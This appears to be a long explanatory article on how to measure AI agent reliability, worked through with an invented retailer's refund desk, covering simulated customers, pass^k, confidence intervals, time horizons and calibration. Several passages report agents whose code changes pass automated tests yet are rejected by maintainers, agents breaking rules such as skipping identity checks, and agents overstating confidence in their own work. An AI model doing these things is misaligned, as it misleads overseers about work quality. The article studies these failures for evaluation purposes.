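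Results also depend on which model plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the agent fixed and changed only the simulated customer, and the agent's success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then recruited people in four countries to play the customer. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five times with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. There were only three tasks at each level, so some of this may be chance. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that a test with one standard simulated customer would have missed.

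The people in both studies were playing a role, whereas *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) used real customers of the financial company Nubank in Brazil. The team compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. Versions that scored well with simulated customers tended to score well with real ones, though four versions are too few to prove much. The team then used over 16,000 simulated conversations to choose a new model for a related agent, and checked the choice in a live A/B test, which assigns customers to the old or the new version. The share of sessions completed without a request for human help rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in customer satisfaction. Nubank uses simulation to discard weak candidates and doesn't expect it to reproduce live figures.

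It would be risky to expect simulated users to give the same results as real ones. *UserArena* (2026) compares eight simulators of online shoppers with a real A/B test of two ways to rank products. All eight favoured the same ranking as the real shoppers, but the size of the effect ranged from almost nothing to 2.15 times the real one. The closest simulator produced 0.71 times the real effect. These shoppers clicked on products and didn't negotiate with an agent, so the result may not carry over to refund requests.

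*UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that a simulated customer can also spoil a test without changing the score, by giving away information too early, inventing facts or ending the conversation too soon. Companies don't always check how closely their simulated customers resemble real ones. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer service agents already in use, acknowledges that its developers haven't yet measured this.

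The retailer can check its own customer simulator using past conversations. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) describes two methods. One is to replay a real conversation up to some point, have the simulator write the customer's next message, and compare it with what the customer actually wrote. The other is to generate whole conversations, which makes faults easier to notice, although an odd conversation may result from the agent's replies rather than the simulator's.

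Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard. At the refund desk, employees from other departments could play the customer in 40 of the 200 cases. Simulated customers are good enough for choosing between two versions of the agent. But if the agent succeeds 97% of the time with them and 88% with employees, the retailer should plan for a rate closer to 88%.

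### Passing the tests and being accepted

A run that passes every automated check may still produce work the recipient doesn't want. The best evidence comes from programming, where automated tests are standard. SWE-bench Verified is a public test of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A script grades each solution by running tests on the changed code.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by people. The maintainers didn't know who had written each one. The projects had already accepted all 47 human changes, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided the agents' approval rates by 68%, so an approval rate of 34% would count as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still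 have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests, and the agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the problem.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and today's models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after getting comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

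Automated tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, and such tests may reject a different solution that works. When METR's maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. In that sample, the tests were too lenient much more often than they were too strict.

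Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a test of whether maintainers would accept a code change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, much of it turning their own standards into criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet before the maintainer would accept it. A change that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of all the criteria it meets.

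Both code and language models grade the agent's work. Code checks that the program works and that the agent changed only what it needed to. It also runs the agent's tests on the original, faulty program, where they should fail. If a valid solution uses unexpected names, a language model adapts the tests. An LLM judge also assesses the quality of the code. The task's author then tries to get a bad solution past the graders and to write a good one that they reject.

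One task required a new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines another way. The output was the same, so the code would have passed a test that checked only the output. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had classified this flaw as a blocker.

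Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the agent should fix both. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. These scores are weighted, so they don't mean that maintainers would accept 45.5% of the changes. Written criteria replace a maintainer's review of each solution, and they can miss an objection that nobody foresaw.

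The retailer can divide its own criteria in the same way. The blockers are the requirements that a run issue exactly one refund, for the right amount and to the right card, and say nothing false in the reply. Tone and length affect only the score. Both the customer and the accounts department have to accept the work, and the accounts department must match every refund to an order. The retailer should therefore show the accountants a sample of runs that passed. If they reject any, the list of blockers is incomplete.

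## How much testing does a claim of reliability need?

After grading, the invented retailer has five verdicts on each of its 200 cases. It wants to use them to make claims such as "the agent gets 97% of refunds right" or "the agent won't pay a stranger £5,000". A test of this size supports the first claim only loosely and can't support the second.

### Two ways to count repeated runs

Evaluators summarise repeated runs of a case with two similarly written measures. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Both equal the ordinary success rate when k is 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

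The right measure depends on whether someone can pick out the good run. A programmer who asks for ten versions of a function can test them all and keep one that works, so pass@10 suits her. The retailer can't issue ten refunds and keep only the correct one. The two measures can differ widely. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results on OSWorld, a public set of desktop computer tasks. An agent running GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times.

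If an agent succeeds on a case with probability p, and its runs are independent, then pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. But p is unknown, and substituting the observed success rate gives a biased estimate. Suppose p is 0.5 and the agent gets two runs. It has a 25% chance of passing both, which gives an estimated pass^2 of 1, and a 50% chance of passing only one, which gives an estimate of 0.25. The estimate averages 0.375, while the true pass^2 is 0.25.

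Counting groups of runs avoids the bias. If the agent passes a case in four of five runs, those five runs form ten different pairs, and both runs succeeded in six of them. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 0.6. In general, for c successes in n runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The evaluator applies the formula to each case and averages the results. When k equals n, pass^k is the share of cases that the agent passed in all n runs.

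The averaging has to come last because two agents with the same success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every case has a pass^5 of 0.9^5, or 59%. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of cases and always fails on the rest has a pass^5 of 90%. Raising the average success rate to the k-th power gives the right answer only when runs are independent, as Gupta (2025) notes in *ReliabilityBench*. Runs aren't independent in a set that mixes easy and hard cases, because a success makes it more likely that the case is easy and that the next run will succeed too.

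*𝜏-knowledge*, a test from Sierra, which makes customer service agents, shows how large this effect can be. The agent works for a fictional bank with 698 internal documents. A typical case requires information from about 19 of them and nine or ten tool calls. When Sierra released the test in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. If all the cases had been equally hard for GPT-5.5, its pass^4 would have been about 2% (0.374^4).

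Dividing pass^4 by pass^1 gives the chance that, after one success, the next three runs of the same case also succeed. This is 55% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 also solved more cases. A bank couldn't hand over this work at a 37% success rate, but it could look for what the cases the model solves consistently have in common.

### The margin of error on a success rate

Suppose the retailer ran each of its 200 cases once and the agent passed 180, or 90%. Another 200 requests would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much such figures typically vary:

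standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 2.1 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. That is 4.2 points here, so the true rate could plausibly be from 86% to 94%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

This formula is unreliable near 100%. It would give an agent that passes all 200 cases a margin of zero, as if the test had proved it perfect. An interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 works better there. For an agent that passes 194 of 200 random cases, or 97%, it runs from 93.6% to 98.6%. At 2,000 requests a month, that means 28 to 128 wrong results. The retailer's staff get 60 wrong, so the agent could make about half as many errors as they do or about twice as many. Measuring a 97%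 success rate to within one point either way would take about 1,100 cases.

### Why 1,000 runs aren't 1,000 observations

The retailer ran each case five times, but it would be wrong to put n = 1,000 into the formula and report a margin of 1.9 points. If the agent always did the same thing on the same case, the four extra runs would add no information, and the retailer would still have only 200 observations.

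Most agents are somewhere between perfect repetition and complete independence. Statisticians describe how far apart they are with the within-case correlation, which is 1 if runs of the same case always agree and 0 if knowing one result doesn't help to predict another. At a 90% success rate, a correlation of 0.6 means that if one run fails, a second run of the same case fails 64% of the time, compared with 10% if the runs were independent. With m runs per case, the number of independent observations that the runs are worth is:

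effective number = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

= 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 294

| Cases | Runs per case | Total runs | Effective number | Margin at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | ±4.2 points |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 250 | ±3.7 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 294 | ±3.4 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 323 | ±3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |

Even with unlimited runs, the 200 cases would estimate the success rate no more precisely than 333 independent ones. Repeating cases is the only way to measure consistency, and five runs are enough to show which cases the agent gets right every time. To get a more precise success rate, the retailer should spend its money on new cases.

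The retailer can get the margin right without knowing the correlation. It can average the five verdicts within each case and treat the 200 averages as its observations, because their spread already reflects how much the runs agree.

Different cases can also be related. If 20 of the retailer's cases came from one faulty batch of kettles, the agent would probably pass or fail most of them together. METR's test of software skills, for example, has about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks. METR gives each task in a large family less weight and calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and recalculates the result each time. The spread shows how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the test.

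The retailer's 96.9% is a weighted average, so its margin of error also has to account for the weights. If the correlation is 0.6 among both the ordinary cases and the rare or expensive ones, the margin is about 1.9 percentage points. The agent could then make between 25 and 99 mistakes a month, so the retailer still can't tell whether the agent is better than the staff.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the ordinary cases, because they make up 96% of the work. Testing more requests that involve gift cards or split payments would hardly narrow the overall margin, but it would help the retailer decide what to do with those requests. The agent succeeded on 70% of them in the test, and its true success rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

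### Comparing two versions of an agent

Engineers often need to know whether a change helped, and they can find out with fewer cases if both versions attempt the same ones. Suppose the old version passes 180 of the 200 cases in a single run and the new one passes 188. If each version had faced its own random set of cases, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5.3 points, larger than the four-point improvement.

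When both versions are tested on the same cases, the engineers can ignore every case that both passed or both failed. Say the new version fixed ten cases and broke two. If the versions were equally good, each of those 12 changes would be as likely to be a break as a fix. A split of ten to two or worse, in either direction, would then happen only 3.9% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. If the new version had instead fixed 18 cases and broken ten, the net gain would still be eight, but a split at least that uneven would happen about 19% of the time. The engineers should look at the broken cases either way, since one of them could be a refund to the wrong person.

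This comparison is called McNemar's test. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues applied it to tasks that an agent solved in all three of its runs. When they rewrote unclear instructions to spell out what counted as success, the number of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved every time rose by a net 48. When they removed the randomness from the models' choice of words, two small models gained about 20 consistently solved tasks each, but a third lost 20.

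When METR replaced its testing software, it compared results from the old and new versions on the same tasks, and two of five models scored significantly higher with the old one (*Time Horizon 1.1*). A company that changes the model and the agent harness at the same time can't tell which one caused a difference in results.

Pairing helps less when a company compares an agent with its staff, because the two may make quite different mistakes. Suppose staff get 3% of requests wrong, the agent gets 1.5% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. The retailer would need about 1,500 random cases, or about three weeks of requests, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Its 200 cases are enough to detect an agent that is much worse than the staff, but too few to establish that an agent makes half as many mistakes.

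### Ruling out rare failures

If an agent passes every case, the natural question is how bad it could still be. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^299 chance of passing 299 independent cases in a row, which is just under 5%. After 299 cases without a failure, the retailer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The general formula is:

cases needed = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − failure rate), rounded up

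| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free cases needed | Time for 2,000 requests a month to supply them |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 3% of the time | 99 | Under two days |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 | Under five days |
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time | 2,995 | Six weeks |
| Fails less than 0.01% of the time | 29,956 | 15 months |
| Fails less than 0.001% of the time | 299,572 | 12½ years |

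When an agent passes every test case, dividing three by the number of cases gives roughly the highest plausible failure rate. If the retailer's agent passed 200 random cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

The test cases must be different and drawn at random from the real work. Running 60 cases five times each doesn't count as 300. The number needed also depends on the grader. The hypothetical judge from the previous section passed 40% of bad runs, so with that judge the retailer would need 498 clean passes, not 299, to support the 1% claim.

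A retailer that planned in advance to allow at most one failure would need 473 test cases to claim a failure rate below 1%. If the engineers fix the fault behind a failure and continue, they are testing a different agent, so the count should start again from zero.

The last row of the table is the stricter end of the range that Rabanser and colleagues suggested for unsupervised, high-stakes work. No refund desk will run 299,572 test cases, and the policy and the model would change before it finished. So a company can't show that a disaster is rare enough by testing ordinary requests.

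The retailer can support a stronger claim by testing the dangerous situation directly. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt to redirect someone else's refund. If the agent handles all of 299 different attempts correctly, the retailer can claim that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed, or fewer than one in 100,000 requests overall. This claim assumes that attacks are that rare and that the invented ones resemble those the desk will face. Real attackers who find a weakness will use it repeatedly, which undermines both assumptions.

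The retailer doesn't have to rely on the agent to prevent large mistaken refunds. If the payment system rejects any refund above £100 that lacks a supervisor's approval, the agent cannot issue a mistaken £5,000 refund on its own. Ordinary software can enforce that limit, and engineers can test it with a handful of cases.

### How errors add up over long work

Short tasks give an agent few chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, it completes 10 steps correctly 90% of the time, 20 steps 82% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. The true figures can be better, since agents often notice and correct their own mistakes, or worse, since an early mistake may make later ones more likely.

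The best-known measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR, whose 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the "time horizon", the length of task that an agent can complete with a given probability. Length here means the time a human expert needs, and the agent may be much faster. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, runs each agent on them several times, and fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is always shorter.

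METR estimated that GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). An agent that can do an expert's two-hour task half the time may thus need to be limited to tasks of under half an hour to succeed four times in five. A company that wants 97% or 99% reliability would need to consider even shorter tasks.

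METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an accurate figure would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and time. A few broken tasks could also change the result. Telling a 99% success rate from a 98% one takes hundreds of tasks of about the same length, but METR has about 230 in total, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours.

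The longest horizons are also uncertain because METR has few long tasks with which to measure them. In May 2026 it warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR excluded the few tasks it had made public, the estimate fell to just over seven hours.

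A plausible systematic error in the human times could also make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, according to ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis of the data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. But the speed at which horizons grow changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence that agents are improving quickly than of how long a particular agent can work.

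Agents are improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra, when tested on longer tasks, can complete work that takes a person about a week.

These figures apply to self-contained software tasks with clear success criteria, attempted by people who are new to the project. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves reading and clicking on a screen. Results inside companies are also more modest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that take people two to four hours.

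Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between time horizons extrapolated from public test scores and AI companies' internal figures widens when people demand more reliability. At 80% success, his extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because METR didn't measure the extrapolated horizons. But the companies' own figures are a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job an agent can take over.

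### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

It would be convenient to calculate the 99% horizon from the 50% one. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple rule that would make this possible. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in human time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance with a half-life:

success rate = 0.5^(task length / 50% horizon)

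An agent would succeed 25% of the time on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon would be about one sixty-ninth of it. The table compares these predictions with METR's figures, the first two of which come from tdo.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant rate | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
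| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | A little over 1 h |

The rule is too optimistic for all three models, and most of all for the strongest. Part of the discrepancy may come from the curve METR fits to its data. Agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes, and METR found that these failures flatten the whole curve. When it treated every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to more than two hours. With a 50% horizon of nine hours, a constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so the prediction is much closer to the estimate than before. Using a different curve that fits the data about equally well can also double the 80% horizon. The table on its own therefore doesn't refute Ord's rule.

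GPT-5's results on individual tasks are harder to reconcile with the assumption that all tasks of the same length have the same failure rate. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Under that assumption, it would succeed on each task between 40% and 63% of the time. With METR's usual six runs per task, it would then have solved fewer than 7% of the tasks every time.

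A task's length is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular agent can do it. The failure rate might still be constant within each task but differ between tasks. The rule would then be much less useful, because a company would have to measure the rate for its own work before predicting anything. If about half the attempts at the mixed tasks succeeded, the within-case correlation in this group would be about 0.67, slightly more than the 0.6 assumed for the refund desk.

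In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found another departure from the rule. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks, but beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Under a constant rate, GPT-5 should fail about 1% of two-minute tasks and 14% of half-hour ones.

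Estimates at high reliability depend heavily on the choice of curve. GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about two minutes if it failed at a constant rate, but about half a minute if METR's curve continued with the same shape. Both figures are extrapolations, so a company that needs 99% reliability on a five-minute job can't use either curve to establish whether an agent meets that standard.

Refunds are short tasks that don't depend on one another, so errors don't compound from one customer to the next. METR similarly describes a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The refund desk therefore needs an agent that hardly ever fails a three-minute task, rather than one with a long time horizon. A long horizon doesn't guarantee this reliability, as the occasional failures on METR's easiest tasks show.

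If an accounts department's monthly close has 12 stages and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time, with no corrections, it completes the whole close correctly only 69% of the time. The department has to test the full process, because good results on separate stages don't show how mistakes in one stage affect the next. But each full test is expensive, and past records provide only 12 closes a year to test on. Even 20 successful closes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 14%. Until it has more evidence, the department should have someone check the figures between stages to catch mistakes before they carry forward.

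## What does a success rate leave out?

A success rate counts an agent's failures without describing them. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each succeed on 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, which takes a few seconds to fix. The other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. To measure differences like this, the researchers break their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

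The general assistant tasks in their study came from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or reason over several steps. The customer service tasks were 26 airline cases from τ-bench. The researchers left out another 24 that an earlier audit had found faulty. Each agent ran every task five times under normal conditions, then repeated the tasks with reworded requests, with failing tools and with data in altered formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and an LLM judge searched the transcript for broken rules.

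The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* in late November 2026.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often | 0.77–0.90 |
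| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay the same | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with altered data formats, divided by normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
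| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations were when the agent did break a rule | 0.39–0.88 |

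### Consistency

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs of a case, its outcome consistency on that case is:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. A case passed four times in five (p = 0.8) scores 0.36. The agent's overall score is the average over all cases. Unlike pass^k, this metric also gives a high score to an agent that fails every time. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80.

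An early version of the paper used a different formula, which was wrong:

1 − s² / (p × (1 − p))

Here s² is the sample variance of the runs, which statisticians use to estimate the spread in a larger population. Its denominator is one less than the number of runs, so it is slightly larger than the spread in the runs themselves. With four passes in five, s² is 0.20 and p × (1 − p) is 0.16, so the formula gives −0.25, which the software raised to 0. Every other mixture of passes and failures also scored 0 for this reason, so a case passed four times in five scored the same as one passed twice.

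The corrected formula divides the spread in the observed runs by 0.25, the largest spread that pass-or-fail results can have, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives (2p − 1)². Princeton's *Methodology* page still gives the faulty formula, so a company using the metric should copy it from the published paper.

Even the corrected score depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every case should score 0, but with five runs per case it will average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck. Two agents' scores are comparable only if both agents had the same number of runs per case.

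Resource consistency matters mainly for budgets. Rabanser and colleagues describe a data analysis agent that makes three tool calls on one run and 47 on another run of the same request. The dashboard's scores correspond to cost, time or number of calls typically varying by roughly 21% to 39% around the average.

### When different routes matter

The metric for action order counts the additions, removals and replacements needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, divides that count by the length of the longer run, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the refund agent usually verifies the customer's identity, looks up the order, reads the policy, pays the refund and replies. A run that reads the policy before looking up the order differs by two replacements out of five actions, so it scores 0.6 against the usual run. A run that only skips the identity check differs by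 one removal out of five, so it scores 0.8.

Skipping the identity check is dangerous, yet it scores better than the harmless swap, so the retailer shouldn't set a target for this number. A grader that requires the check is a better safeguard.

An agent's work is harder to audit, review or undo when it does the same job in different ways each time. But Rabanser and colleagues accept that this variation can also be an advantage, since an agent with several ways to do a job may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. For a brainstorming tool, variation in the results is desirable as well.

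In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested which differences between runs are associated with failure. Six models attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and scheduling a meeting, ten times each. They usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied what they entered into them. When a model's tool sequences were very similar from run to run, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were less similar. Differences in what the models entered had no clear relationship with success.

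The study's design accounts for part of the link between tool sequence and success, because any run that left out a required tool automatically failed. The finding about entries needs some care when applied to refunds, since refunding £83 instead of £38 matters in a way that searching for "alice" instead of "Alice" doesn't. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", produced much less consistent entries than specific ones. Yagubyan concludes that writing clearer tasks improves consistency more than switching models does.

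Failed runs can differ too, even when the grader gives them the same verdict. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two small models place orders in a simulated medical records system, running each task five times. In one set-up, an 8-billion-parameter model placed at least one order in 43 of the 50 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. Sometimes it left out the order, and sometimes it recorded a different value or dose. In 22 of the 43, the test still reported the same failure all five times. The researchers warn that these rates don't generalise to other models, but the retailer can use the same method. If a refund case fails five times, somebody should check whether the agent refused the customer each time or paid her twice on one of the runs.

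### Robustness

To measure robustness to rewording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each request with the abbreviations, typos and unfinished sentences people really type. If an agent succeeds on 90% of the original requests and 81% of the reworded ones, its score is 0.81 / 0.90, or 0.9. Scores can't go above 1.

In the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of a simulated failure, most often a time-out or a server error. In the environment test, the researchers changed the format of the data but not its meaning. For example, the field flight_number became flightNumber, and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

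Of the 15 agents on the dashboard, 12 kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two did so when requests were reworded. The researchers find this counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems like a bigger problem than a reworded request.

The mildness of the fault test may explain much of it. According to the published pseudocode, the software around the tools retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees a failure only if all three retries fail:

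0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 2.1% of calls

In a run with ten tool calls, the agent would have an 81% chance of never encountering a fault, so the high scores are weak evidence that agents can handle broken tools. The rewording test may instead have been too harsh, because a language model wrote the new versions and may have changed the meaning of some requests.

Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. In τ-bench's airline tasks, a reworded request still leads to one of a few possible actions, whereas in GAIA's open-web tasks it can start a completely different search. Refunds are more like the airline tasks. The retailer's 200 cases also come from real messages, so they already include typos and half-finished sentences.

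The retailer should worry more about faults. Suppose the payment system issues the £38 refund but times out before confirming it. An agent that retries without first checking whether the refund exists will pay twice. Random faults rarely produce this exact situation, so the retailer should write a test case for it.

### Safety

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm the violation could do:

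safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. Breaking a rule counts even if nothing bad happens, as when an agent skips the identity check and the caller turns out to own the account.

Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones. On τ-bench, the most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount, an error a refund desk needs to avoid. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge the violations and acknowledge that an LLM judge has its own reliability problems.

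An agent can have a high safety score and still be unacceptable. If the refund agent committed a serious violation in 2% of requests, it would score 0.98, but the retailer would have 40 serious incidents a month. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results on other measures can't offset poor safety.

### Predictability

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. To measure this, the researchers sort tasks into ten bands by stated confidence and take the difference between average confidence and success rate in each band. They average these differences, weighted by the number of tasks in each band, and subtract the result from 1. Suppose the refund agent states 90% confidence on half its requests and gets 80% of them right, and states 60% on the other half and gets 60% right.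 The average difference is 0.05, so its calibration is 0.95.

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated without showing which requests are likely to fail. An agent that succeeds on 70% of requests and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which requests to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An agent that always states 70% scores 0.5, the same as confidence assigned at random.

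The Brier score covers both qualities:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that states 90% confidence loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds on 80.0% of tasks, but its discrimination is only 0.54.

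Other studies have found agents badly overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to review solutions to 100 programming tasks and estimate the chance that each was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the solutions were correct. Discrimination was between 0.51 and 0.58 for all three models. Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better, perhaps because seeing a plausible solution raises a model's confidence, but the difference could be due to chance. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) still found every model it tested overconfident about command-line tasks, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

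*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) offers one explanation. A program that crashes gives the agent a clear sign that something is wrong, but a web search nearly always returns something, and agents tend to treat finding a document as evidence that their answer is right. In the refund agent's case, the payment system can reject a refund, but looking up the wrong order produces no error.

### Sending uncertain requests to staff

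If stated confidence were accurate, the retailer could let the agent handle the requests it was sure about and send the rest to staff. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out where to draw the line. The agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least:

threshold = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

Suppose a review costs the invented retailer £2 and a wrong refund costs it £40 on average. If staff are always right, the threshold is 95%. If they get 3% of the requests wrong, escalating costs another £1.20 per request on average, and the threshold falls to 92%.

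The rule loses money when the agent is overconfident. If the agent states 95% confidence on requests that it gets right only 80% of the time, each one costs an average of £8 in errors, when sending it to staff would have cost £3.20. The retailer can recalibrate by replacing the stated confidence with the success rate it measured in the test at similar confidence levels. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking cases but needed this correction before it could be read as a probability.

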